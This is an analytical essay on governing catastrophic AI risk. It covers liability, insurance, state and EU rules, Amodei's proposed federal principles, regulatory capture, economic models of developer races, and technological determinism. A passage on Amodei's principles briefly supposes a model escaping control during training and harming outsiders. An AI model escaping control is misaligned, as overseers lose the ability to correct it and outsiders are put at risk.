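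The calculation depends on unknown numbers, especially the ratio of near misses to disasters. Developers could also learn to prevent near misses without making a disaster any less likely. In the example, a developer that only halved its near misses would still save $9.5 billion. Weil concedes this in the discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, but answers that courts should set damages according to how closely the smaller harm is correlated with the larger risk, so that developers save little by suppressing harmless warning signs.

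In a post for LawAI, a legal research institute, Weil accepts two limits on what courts can do. Some disasters may give no warning, so courts would have nothing to punish beforehand. Courts also cannot reasonably hold a developer responsible for accidents its rivals cause, even if its progress made them hurry.

Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung conclude that liability should mainly fill gaps until proper regulation arrives. Weil (2024) disagrees in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, because liability addresses the central problem that developers impose risks on others without paying for them. It also leaves the choice of precautions to the people who know the model best. That advantage holds for accidents that a company can pay for, but for an accident that would destroy the company or the court, liability depends on near misses happening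 first.

### Insurance

Insurance could supply some of the money that a developer lacks. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) recommends that governments require frontier developers to insure against catastrophes. Insurers would then insist on minimum precautions, since they would lose money on careless clients. In a talk at Harvard, Weil proposed that the required cover grow with a model's dangerous capabilities, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*.

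Suppose the law makes the developer buy $150 billion of cover on top of its own $50 billion. An insurer that charges exactly the average loss would charge $3 billion at a 2 percent risk and $1.5 billion at a 1 percent risk. Delaying would therefore cut the premium by $1.5 billion and the developer's own average loss by $0.5 billion, saving $2 billion in total, just enough to pay for the delay. This works only if the insurer can tell that the delay halved the risk. If it charges careful and careless developers the same, the developer has no more reason to wait than it had without insurance.

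Finding so much cover for an accident that has never happened would be difficult. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) discusses several ways to do it:

- Developers could form a mutual, a not-for-profit insurer that they own together.
- Insurers could sell catastrophe bonds, whose buyers earn interest but lose money if the disaster happens.
- A law could make the rest of the industry pay whatever the responsible company can't, much as American nuclear operators share the cost of a large accident.

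Four developers with $50 billion each could pay victims $200 billion through a mutual insurer. Each would still risk only its own $50 billion, so the mutual would make them safer only if members inspected one another and charged the careless ones more. Developers know enough about AI to do this. Investors in catastrophe bonds know far less, and *Underwriting the Agent Economy* identifies that gap as a main obstacle to selling the bonds.

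Some insurers are trying to avoid the risk instead. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability policies. A business that has a policy with this exclusion must pay for such harm itself. This gives it a reason to choose its AI carefully, but if it can't pay, the victim gets nothing.

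### Disclosure, fines and audits

Three American states have passed laws on frontier AI. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by John Bailey, finds that the laws in California, New York and Illinois all concentrate on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois passed SB 315 in 2026.

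Disclosure helps buyers, insurers and courts judge a risk, but it barely changes what the developer stands to gain or lose. California's SB 53, as signed, allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, and the delay in the example would cost 2,000 times as much. Companies can also treat the paperwork as a formality. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, notes that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with SB 53 and kept a separate policy for its own use. He values developers' published risk reports but doubts that the law could stop a company from gaming them.

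European fines are large enough to affect a developer's decisions. The European Union's AI Act allows the European Commission to fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is more. Under the Act's original timetable, the Commission could begin imposing these fines in August 2026. A developer with a turnover of $80 billion could owe $2.4 billion. If skipping the delay broke the Act, the developer in the example would wait if it thought the chance of the maximum fine was above about 62 percent. A regulator that rarely catches offenders, or usually settles for less than the maximum, would not change the developer's decision.

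Audits let someone outside the company check its claims. But a developer that chooses and pays its own auditor can look for a lenient one. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes a panel where Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, raised this conflict of interest. Utah's legislators are considering whether to require audits and how to prevent the conflict. At the same event, Matt Schruers, head of the Computer and Communications Industry Association, said legislators must first decide what an audit would measure.

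Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, designed a system of "regulatory markets" to address part of this. The government sets the result it wants, such as a maximum level of risk, and licenses private companies to act as regulators. Every developer has to hire one. The regulators compete to find cheaper ways of meeting the government's target, and they lose their licences if they let clients miss it.

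This should work well for frequent, measurable failures. Rare disasters are harder, because a bad regulator can go years without one. If a regulator's clients together run a 2 percent risk of disaster each year, there is an 82 percent chance that ten years will pass without one. For a regulator whose clients run a 1 percent risk, the chance is 90 percent. The government could not tell the two regulators apart by their records, so it would have to examine their methods, which would require much of the expertise it had hoped to leave to them.

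### Amodei's five principles

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, supported disclosure laws until 2026 because he thought rules written too early might miss the real dangers. By June he had changed his mind. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares frontier models to aircraft, which an American manufacturer can't put into service until the Federal Aviation Administration certifies them. He proposed that qualified outsiders test the largest models for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Under his proposal, the government could block a model that failed.

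Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026) goes further and outlines five principles for a federal law. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) details each one.

| Principle | What the law would require | What would change |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Developers assess the risks when they start to train a frontier model, use it internally or release it, and they disclose serious incidents | Outsiders learn how large the risks are |
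| Testing and auditing | A government agency or an approved third party tests models, and authorities can block release, training or internal use | A developer can no longer choose to run an unacceptable risk |
| Embedded evaluators | Independent evaluators work inside the company with access close to an employee's | The company finds it harder to hide what it knows |
| A limit on recursive self-improvement | Developers wait about 60 to 90 days before they use a much more capable model to improve the next one, and the regulator can extend the wait | People have time to study a model before it helps to build its successor |
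| Pacing | Authorities can stop training or deployment if safety and security fall below the standard for a model's capability | Capability can't run far ahead of safety work |

Unlike liability or a fine, the power to block a model works regardless of how much of the damage the developer would bear, because the developer no longer decides alone. The proposals also cover risks that arise inside the company. A model that escapes control during training can harm outsiders before it has any customers, so buyers' caution could not have prevented the harm.

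InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that, under Amodei's proposal, companies could still owe damages after meeting every new requirement. But Amodei would keep the usual standard, under which a company pays if it fails to take reasonable care. Weil objects to this standard because victims would still have to prove what went wrong inside the company. Amodei rejects the view that liability alone is enough.

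Anthropic has begun to apply some of the five principles to itself, and the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence recommends steps similar to embedded evaluators, but none of the five is federal law. Mowshowitz supports the principles but asks who would write the tests and what would happen to a company that did badly. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, thinks the principles don't go far enough. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that he and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for people to control.

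Others think Amodei asks for too much. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) points out that any bill must survive the veto of a president who prefers light regulation. Londono would welcome a narrow law that deals with the main concerns without holding back innovation.

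### Would the rules protect the largest developers?

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains control of its own regulation and uses it to keep competitors out. In October 2025, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of pursuing this. He blamed its campaigning for a wave of state rules that hurt start-ups.

The accusation has force because much of the cost of compliance is fixed. Suppose that lawyers, audits and reports cost every developer $20 million a year. A company with revenue of $80 billion would spend 0.025 percent of it on compliance. A start-up with revenue of $50 million would spend 40 percent, and might close or sell itself to the larger company. Schruers argued at the panel in December 2026 that if rules differ from state to state, small businesses bear the heaviest burden, and some may withdraw from the strictest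 states.

Legislators can answer much of this objection by exempting small developers. Anthropic's June proposal, as described in The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, would apply only to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁵ calculations and that either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. The start-up in the example would pay nothing unless its research spending passed the $1 billion threshold. A company that had just reached $500 million in revenue would spend 4 percent of it on compliance.

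Others besides Anthropic support such limits, including Dean Ball, who later worked in the same White House as Sacks. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that the law should cover large developers as companies, instead of particular models or uses. Rules about uses can burden every business that adopts AI, and a definition based on a model's training soon goes out of date.

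An exemption for small companies becomes riskier as training methods improve, because those companies may eventually be able to build models as dangerous as the ones only large companies can build today. Anthropic suggests reviewing the exemption's limits every year and, over time, basing them on capability. But each time a regulator lowers the limits, it brings back some of the problem that Sacks described.

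Liability is less open to his objection because a company pays according to the harm it does, so a start-up that hurts nobody owes nothing. But a start-up has less to lose than a large developer, so liability restrains it less unless it must buy insurance. The premium might then be too high for a small company with a dangerous model, which would be a barrier to entry, but one based on the risk to other people.

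The power to block models is easier to abuse than a reporting rule, because officials could approve a friendly company's model and delay its rival's. Amodei wants the law to limit the power to named risks and to guard against political favouritism, and he accepts that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions. Bailey prefers to begin with mandatory transparency, because AI changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. Transparency rules give officials fewer chances to favour a company, but as the fines in SB 53 show, they also do less to change how much a developer earns by rushing.

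Large companies might gain even more from a weak federal law that cancels stronger state ones. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported in September that Senate negotiators wanted a duty of care for AI companies and a power to block unsafe models. Their draft would also override state AI laws. A proposed Frontier AI Act would override them for three years, which Fiefia called "a lifetime in AI". Amodei opposes most such overrides and wants states to be free to go further than Congress. His position fits poorly with a plan to capture a single national regulator, although Anthropic could still profit from rules that it can meet more easily than its rivals can. At the December panel, neither Fiefia nor Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center expected Congress to pass a comprehensive AI law within a year.

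## Why competition can make developers too fast

A developer without rivals can release a dangerous model too early, because other people bear most of the damage. Competition gives developers a second reason to hurry, which applies even to a developer that would lose everything in a disaster. People who want AI companies to slow down together base their case on this second reason.

Since 2013, economists and AI researchers have built formal models of such races. They reduce a race to a few quantities, such as the size of the prize and the chance of disaster, and work out what self-interested developers would do. These models can't prove that real companies behave this way, but they show what would have to be true for companies to race, and what would stop them.

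### How far ahead a careful team must be

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, describes several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

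A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI succeeds. Armstrong and colleagues call *e* enmity. A team doesn't mind who wins if *e* is 0, and considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1. A company that would lose its whole business to the winner has an *e* close to 1, even if it bears its rivals no ill will.

Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by *D*. The leader wants to be as careful as it can without tempting the runner-up to overtake.

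1. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can overtake only by cutting its own safety below *s* − *D*.
2. Overtaking is therefore worth at most *s* − *D* to the runner-up, which is its chance of building a successful AI.
3. Staying behind is worth *s*(1 − *e*), because the leader succeeds with probability *s* and that success is worth 1 − *e* to the runner-up.
4. The runner-up stays behind if *s*(1 − *e*) ≥ *s* − *D*, which simplifies to *s* ≤ *D*/*e*.

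The leader therefore chooses a safety level of *D*/*e*, or 1 if *D*/*e* is greater than 1.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80 percent. With an enmity of 0.5, it chooses 0.4, and the chance falls to 60 percent. The runner-up then gets 0.2 whether it stays behind (0.4 × 0.5) or overtakes (0.4 − 0.2). If the leader chose 0.5, the runner-up would get 0.25 by staying behind, so it would do better to overtake with a safety level just under 0.3.

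This model includes only the teams in the race, and if there is a disaster, every team loses everything it hoped to gain. Even so, the leader takes risks because if it were more careful, it would lose to a less careful team.

Penalties for disasters can help because they have the same effect as lower enmity. Suppose success is worth $10 billion to a company, and both a rival's success and a disaster leave it with nothing, so its enmity is 1. If the law makes it pay $10 billion after a disaster, a rival's success is halfway between the company's best and worst outcomes, and its enmity falls to 0.5. In the example, that would raise the leader's safety from 0.2 to 0.4.

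### More teams and more information

To compare races of different sizes, Armstrong and colleagues assign each team a random capability between 0 and μ. Dropping every precaution adds only 1 to a team's score, so skill matters more than recklessness when μ is large. The table shows the chance of disaster, calculated from their formulas, when μ is 2 and enmity is 1.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
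|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

When no team knows anything about capabilities, each of *n* teams wins with probability 1/*n*. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of letting a rival win is worth *se*, so the gain is *se*ε/μ. The cut also costs ε/*n*, because a team's carelessness matters only if it wins. The gain and the cost balance when

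*s* = μ / (*en*)

When more teams compete, each is less likely to be the one whose carelessness causes a disaster, but each still gains as much from cutting corners.

When every team knows every capability, extra teams are dangerous because they make the race closer. The average lead is μ/(*n* + 1), which in the table is 0.67 with two teams and 0.33 with five.

Information about rivals' progress is dangerous because teams respond to bad news by taking risks. A team that doesn't know where it stands chooses a moderate level of caution, but if it learns that a rival is right behind it, it takes fewer safety precautions. Because AI models are publicly ranked, today's developers are closer to knowing where they stand than to not knowing.

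Adding teams can lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability, because only weak teams take chances and a weak team rarely beats many rivals. If μ is 10, the chance of disaster falls from 1.3 percent with two teams to 0.5 percent with five.

### Racing for a prize with negative value

Developers must divide limited staff and computing power between speed and safety. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models this choice. In the model, work on speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while work on safety lowers the risk of doom but delays AGI.

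They find that when the same total resources are divided among more firms, the firms spend more on speed and less on safety, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in doom. They also find that firms expect to gain from achieving AGI when the market is below a critical size, but that above this size they race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value.

An example with invented numbers shows how a sensible firm could do this. AGI has a 20 percent chance of destroying 100 of value for every firm, whoever builds it, and otherwise is worth 10 to the firm that builds it first. Winning the race is therefore worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100, or −12, on average, and losing it to a rival is worth −0.2 × 100, or −20. A firm with no rivals would give up and get 0, but a firm that expects its rival to carry on would keep racing, because −12 is better than −20.

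The finding about dividing the industry depends on the total pool of resources being fixed. The supply of advanced chips is roughly fixed in the short run, but new developers can also attract money and engineers from outside the industry. If each firm has more resources, AGI always arrives sooner, but whether the risk of doom rises or falls depends on whether the market is above or below the critical size. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues conclude that mergers, limits on resources, binding commitments or a cautious public competitor could improve welfare in some circumstances.

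### Releasing too early, or waiting for someone else

In *AI Safety and Competition* (2026), the economists Choi, Jeon and Menicucci study two firms that can each release a product that may be unsafe now, or test it privately and decide later. If a firm releases it now, everyone finds out whether it is safe, and the firm withdraws it if it isn't. Private testing gives only a rough answer. A firm that releases before its rival keeps a larger share of the market afterwards, for example because its users' data improves the product.

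In another example with invented numbers, private tests are perfect. There is an 80 percent chance that both firms' products are safe, and otherwise both are unsafe. A firm that releases now loses 3 on average, because its expected liability exceeds its early profit. If the products turn out to be safe, each firm later earns 10 if they released at the same time, but if one released first, it later earns 14 and the other earns 6.

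| | Rival waits | Rival releases now |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm waits** | 8 | 4.8 |
| **Firm releases now** | 8.2 | 5 |

Releasing now is slightly better whatever the rival does, so both firms release and get 5 when both could have had 8.

The result depends on how alike the two products are. A head start brings in extra customers only if both products turn out to be safe, since otherwise there is no rival product to take them from. If the two products' risks were independent, the chance that both were safe would be 64 percent instead of 80. The head start would be worth 0.64 × 4, or 2.56, which is less than the 3 it costs, so both firms would wait. Similarity between companies' models therefore makes early release more profitable, in addition to spreading the same mistakes.

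Competition can also make firms too slow. If private tests are unreliable and the products are alike, each of two firms can learn whether its own product is safe by waiting for the other to release. Each then prefers that the other go first, and Choi and colleagues find that fewer firms may release than would be best for the two together. As the chance of an unsafe product rises, the firms go from releasing too early to releasing too little. When that chance is high enough, neither releases at first, which is also what they would choose together.

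Choi and colleagues also work out how much liability would give a firm with no rivals the right incentive. The ratio of the harm others bear to the harm the firm pays for should equal the ratio of its customers' benefit to its profit. If customers gain $2 for every $1 of profit, the firm should pay for a third of any damage. But when two firms compete, each may still release too early to get ahead of the other, even if liability is right for them jointly. Better liability rules therefore can't always fix the problem alone, and Choi and colleagues see a case for regulating risky releases directly.

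The paper's model depends on firms being able to withdraw a product and stop the harm. That is realistic for a faulty chatbot, but nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it.

### When firms would rather slow down together

In the earlier example of firms A and B, hurrying was better for each firm whatever the other did. That changes if hurrying could destroy both. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, invites readers to enter their own estimates of the chance of doom.

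Suppose that if either firm hurries, there is a 30 percent chance of a disaster that wipes out both firms' profits. If B tests, A earns 3 by testing and expects 0.7 × 4, or 2.8, by hurrying, so it tests. If B hurries, A faces the same risk either way and expects 0.7 by testing and 1.4 by hurrying, so it hurries. Each firm now does better by making the same choice as the other.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find a similar pattern in a race that goes on indefinitely. Two firms choose their development speed at every moment, from 0 to 1. Meanwhile, safety research raises the level of capability that is safe at a fixed speed *g*, between 0 and 1. While both firms stay at or below that level, there is no risk. If either goes above it, both are exposed to a disaster that would end their profits for good. Firm *i* earns profit at the rate

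exp(α*A*ᵢ − β*A*ⱼ)

where *A*ᵢ is its own capability and *A*ⱼ is its rival's. Its own progress raises its profit at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers it at the smaller rate β. Racing means developing at full speed, and pacing means advancing no faster than safety does. The outcome depends on the effective hazard, which measures how dangerous racing is.

| Effective hazard | Outcome in equilibrium |
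|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | The firms race, and they can't keep up pacing |
| Between the two limits | Both may race or both may pace, depending on what each expects of the other |
| Above (1 − *g*)α | Pacing can last, but racing whatever happens can't |

The two limits differ because a firm gives up more profit by slowing down alone than by slowing down together with its rival. Racing gains 1 − *g* more capability per unit of time than pacing. If both firms race, each firm's profit grows by α − β for every unit of capability, so racing together beats pacing together only if the hazard is below the lower limit. If a rival is going to race anyway, a leader that slows down gives up the full α for every unit of capability it forgoes, so slowing down is worthwhile only at a higher hazard.

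If α is 2, β is 1 and *g* is 0.5, the limits are 0.5 and 1. If faster safety research raises *g* to 0.9, the limits fall to 0.1 and 0.2. A constant hazard of 0.3 would rule out lasting pacing when *g* is 0.5 but sustain it when *g* is 0.9. Safety research therefore reduces what a firm gives up by waiting, as well as making each model less dangerous.

Between the limits, both firms prefer pacing, but neither can bring it about alone. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing ends up about 1.5 percent worse off than if it had raced from the start. Below the lower limit, both firms do better by racing, so any case for slowing down has to be based on harm to other people.

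Pacing is also harder to start after a long race. If capability is already far beyond the safe level, a leader would have to stop for so long that it would rather keep racing, even if it would have been willing to pace from the beginning.

### Why secrecy gets in the way

Fudenberg and Koh then add a delay between building a model inside a company and releasing it. The rival sees only the released model, so a firm can race in secret for the length of the delay. Below the lower limit, pacing fails however short the delay is. Between the limits, it lasts only if the delay is short enough, and above the upper limit it can last however long the delay is.

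The longest delay the formula allows depends on the danger. With α, β and *g* at 2, 1 and 0.5 and a discount rate of 3, it is about seven times as long at a hazard of 0.9 as at 0.6. When the danger is only just high enough to make pacing attractive, a little secrecy is enough to make pacing fail.

*Racing to Ruin* (2026) concludes that when the risk is high compared with profits, each firm prefers to stop if and only if its rival stops. If the firms can't monitor each other well, the race becomes a war of attrition, in which each holds out, hoping the other will quit first.

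These results appear to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that information makes a race more dangerous, but the two models let firms use information differently. In the 2013 model, teams choose their level of safety once, so they can use information only to judge how close the race is. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can respond to each other over time. If one sees the other break away, it can start racing too, and that threat discourages both from breaking away. Publishing capabilities is therefore most useful when developers are already willing to slow down if others do. Otherwise, the runner-up may just use the information to decide how much safety to cut.

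### How much of the speed comes from the prize

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, tries to quantify the reasons for racing. Gan models three labs during a takeoff, the period between an AI that automates machine learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses how much of its computing power to spend on capability research. A disaster at any of them destroys what all three stand to gain.

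Slower research gives safety work more time, so each extra month reduces the total risk. Gan calculates how large the reduction must be before a lab accepts the delay. For a racing lab the figure is about 8.3 percent a month, and it has three parts:

- **Discounting, 0.25 percent.** Money that arrives later is worth a little less.
- **Shared hazard, 0.5 percent.** A lab's haste endangers all three labs' stakes, but the lab counts only its own.
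- **The contest, 7.5 percent.** Each month of delay lowers the lab's chance of winning the market.

A rule that set one speed for all the labs would leave only the discounting, because no lab could get ahead and the rule would take all three stakes into account. Gan removes the other parts one at a time and finds the following results.

| Case | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of disaster |
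|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| No shared-hazard problem, but the contest remains | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
| No contest, but the shared-hazard problem remains | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Removing the contest alone achieves 91 percent of what the common rule does. Removing the shared-hazard problem alone achieves 61 percent, leaving 39 percent for the contest. The two problems reinforce each other, because a lab that ignores two-thirds of the danger gives three times as much weight to every advantage of speed. Averaged over the two orders of removal, the contest accounts for 65 percent of the gap.

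These figures describe a scenario, and Gan doesn't claim to have estimated them from real companies. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then chose the strength of the contest so that racing labs would spend half their computing power on capability research. The 7.5 percent is what the contest would have to supply if labs raced that fast, and isn't evidence that they do. If the chance of disaster at full speed is 25 percent, the contest's average share falls to 44 percent. If that chance is below about 12 percent, no strength of contest produces the assumed race.

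The comparison between policies may be more useful than the individual numbers. If one lab adopts the common-rule speed alone, its rivals slow only from 50 to 35 percent, and the chance of disaster falls to 57 percent. That reduction is 27 percent of what the rule would achieve if it bound every lab. If every lab raises its spending on safety from 5 to 25 percent of its computing power, the labs use some of the extra safety to go faster, and the chance of disaster falls only to 54 percent. Gan concludes that the White House Accord, which sets no limit on speed, would not slow the race.

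In theory, the race could stop if every lab published its capability research immediately. No lab could then get ahead, so each would slow to the speed a common rule would set. In practice, companies publish late and withhold some findings, and foreign competitors can read whatever they publish.

### How many developers are best?

In Gan's scenario, the chance of disaster is 53 percent with two labs, 75 percent with three and 81 percent with four or five. The chance still rises with the number of labs if each new lab brings its own danger, although each lab may then spend less on speed. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that risk increases with the number of firms, and Armstrong and colleagues find the same in most cases.

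In the race models, having few developers, or only one, reduces accidents that would hurt everyone. This complicates the case for markets, because customers are more likely to get an AI that serves them when they can choose among several developers with different biases. A merger that made the race safer could still leave customers with a worse product, and it would give the merged company more power over everyone else.

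### A race in the laboratory

The race models assume that developers calculate correctly. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished the experiment, and analysed the choices of 338.

Each participant played a company in a two-company race. In every round, each player chose Safe, which moved them forward 1 step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. The table shows what a player earned in each round, in experimental units worth 2 pence each.

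| | Rival plays Safe | Rival plays Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Player plays Safe** | 1 | 0.6 |
| **Player plays Unsafe** | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The player who had gone further won 100 units, or £2, and tied players split the prize. But winners, including those who tied, could suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in the race. Their chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which they had played Unsafe, multiplied by 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

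From the second round on, participants played Unsafe 56.4 percent of the time in the group with a maximum of 90 percent and 55.8 percent of the time in the group with a maximum of 60 percent. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would play safer with the higher maximum. People who took bigger gambles in a separate task were no more likely to play Unsafe.

In the 10 percent group, the figure was 64.0 percent. The researchers added this group later, after seeing early results. About 69 percent of its members came from South Africa, compared with 23 percent of those in the 60 percent group. Once the researchers controlled for nationality and other characteristics, the differences between the groups were no longer statistically significant.

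A large prize for a tiny lead made some risk worthwhile in every group, which may explain why the maximum setback risk mattered so little. In a nine-round race against a rival who always plays Safe, a player who also always plays Safe ties and earns 59 units. A single Unsafe move wins the race outright. Even when the maximum is 90 percent, that move carries only a 10 percent risk of a setback, so the player can expect to earn about 99 units.

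Participants seemed to respond to their rivals. Their odds of playing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high after a rival played Unsafe as after a rival played Safe. This effect was smaller and narrowly missed statistical significance in the type of analysis the researchers had planned in advance.

The evidence is weaker for the finding in the paper's title, that participants who were behind chose Unsafe more often than those who were ahead. In the most detailed analysis, when both players had just played Safe, each extra step of lead reduced the odds of playing Unsafe by about a quarter. That result is barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it is no longer significant if the analysis leaves out what participants did in the first round. For players who had just played Unsafe against a Safe rival, the estimate is slightly in the opposite direction. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge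 that they looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed.

The experiment also can't show that competition itself makes people reckless, because every participant had a rival. A version in which some people developed their technology alone would test that. Setbacks hurt only the player who took the risk, and only a few pounds were at stake, so the results are weak evidence about executives deciding whether to risk a disaster that would harm other people. The results still fit the idea that developers rush when their rivals do.

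### What would prevent a race to the bottom

In all of the models, competition leads to a race to the bottom only under some conditions. The table lists the main conditions that would prevent one and shows how the AI industry in late 2026 compares with each.

| What would prevent it | Where the result comes from | The industry in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The leader is far ahead, or loses little if a rival wins | Armstrong and colleagues | The top two developers' best public models have almost the same score |
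| Arriving first brings little extra profit | Choi and colleagues, Gan | A new top model can charge a premium for about four months |
| Developers believe that racing could easily ruin them | Fudenberg and Koh | Estimates of the danger vary enormously |
| Rivals can soon see what a developer has built | Fudenberg and Koh | Developers keep some of their strongest models private |

Disagreement about the danger may be the hardest obstacle. Fudenberg and Koh assume that firms know and agree on how dangerous racing is. Gan cites surveys in which the typical AI researcher puts the chance of catastrophe at 5 to 10 percent, far below the 75 percent in his main scenario. If one company believes the low figure and its rival believes the high one, the first may keep racing even if the second is willing to slow down.

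The race models also leave out much of the case for markets. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, precautions only slow a team down. In Gan's, labs earn nothing from customers during the takeoff. But customers pay for reliability, so some safety work helps a company win, though only if it prevents faults that customers would notice. Suppose the customers attracted by such precautions made up for half of the speed lost. The leader in the first example, with a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, would then choose a safety of 0.4 instead of 0.2.

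Several of the models also assume a single race, while AI companies have so far run a series of short ones. A developer that loses the lead may regain it two months later, so it has less reason to risk everything on one release. That would change if developers expected recursive self-improvement to make a brief lead permanent. They would then have much more to lose from coming second, which Armstrong and colleagues represent as an enmity close to 1.

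Armstrong and colleagues, Fudenberg and Koh, and Gan also leave out the harm a disaster would do to everyone except the competitors, which makes their models too optimistic.

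## The case that power decides, whatever anyone intends

In the race models, developers choose how careful to be. People who think power decides everything regard that choice as mostly an illusion. They expect that if one company refuses to build something dangerous, another will build it. They also expect careful companies to lose ground until they no longer matter, and companies that promise to be careful to break the promise once keeping it becomes expensive.

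Three separate arguments support the view that power decides. Technological determinism is the view that technology and competition fix the course of events and leave little to choice. The argument from selection is that actors that put winning first survive and grow while others shrink, whatever their intentions. Realism, which comes from the study of international politics, is the view that promises last only while they suit the stronger party.

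The realist argument that power decides can conflict with the determinist argument that nobody can stop a technology. If a powerful government banned a technology and enforced the ban worldwide, only the realists would be right.

### Determinism and simultaneous invention

Mechanize is a start-up that wants to automate the whole economy. Its founders' essay, *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025), compares humanity to a stream flowing into a valley, where barriers can only delay its arrival at the valley floor. The founders expect companies to build AI that replaces human workers in nearly every job, because AI tools that assist people will be less useful. For example, someone still has to operate a better vacuum cleaner, whereas robots could clean a thousand rooms with nobody there.

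Proponents' main evidence is that people often invent the same thing at the same time. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same way to smelt aluminium. Ten years earlier, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray had filed papers for almost identical telephones on the same day. Societies that had no contact with each other also developed similar technologies. When the Spanish reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs had irrigation, street grids, currency and a standing army. Kelly (2010) suggests that if history ran again, much the same inventions would appear in much the same order.

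Barnett and his co-founders think AI fits this pattern. They estimate from Nvidia's revenue that the computing power needed to train a model like GPT-4 first became available around 2020. OpenAI trained GPT-4 about two years later, in 2022.

Simultaneous invention is good evidence that no single inventor is essential. Without Bell, people would probably have had Gray's telephone. But such cases are weaker evidence that people build everything they can, because a list of things invented twice leaves out everything that nobody invented.

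Some useful ideas also went unused for a long time. In *Technocalvinism*, a reply to Mechanize, Drago points out that people in Mesoamerica put wheels on children's toys and built long paved roads, but never used carts. According to Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould affected bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939. Bacterial illnesses were killing about 300,000 Americans a year at the time.

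Barnett and colleagues accept that countries have restricted some technologies, but argue that this is easy when a technology has a good substitute, as nuclear power had in coal and gas. Nuclear weapons have no substitute, and several countries built them despite efforts to stop their spread. In the 1990s, the US government tried to restrict strong encryption, but gave up within five years as the software spread over the internet. Barnett and colleagues therefore claim only that people will build any technology that offers a quick and overwhelming economic or military advantage.

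Drago objects that nobody could prove this claim wrong. Whenever people decline to build something, a determinist can reply that it must not have offered an overwhelming advantage. The objection is fair unless someone estimates the advantage independently of whether people built it.

The claim is also compatible with delay, which is what most people who want to slow AI down are asking for. In Gan's scenario, labs under a common speed limit eventually build the same AI, but with far less risk of disaster.

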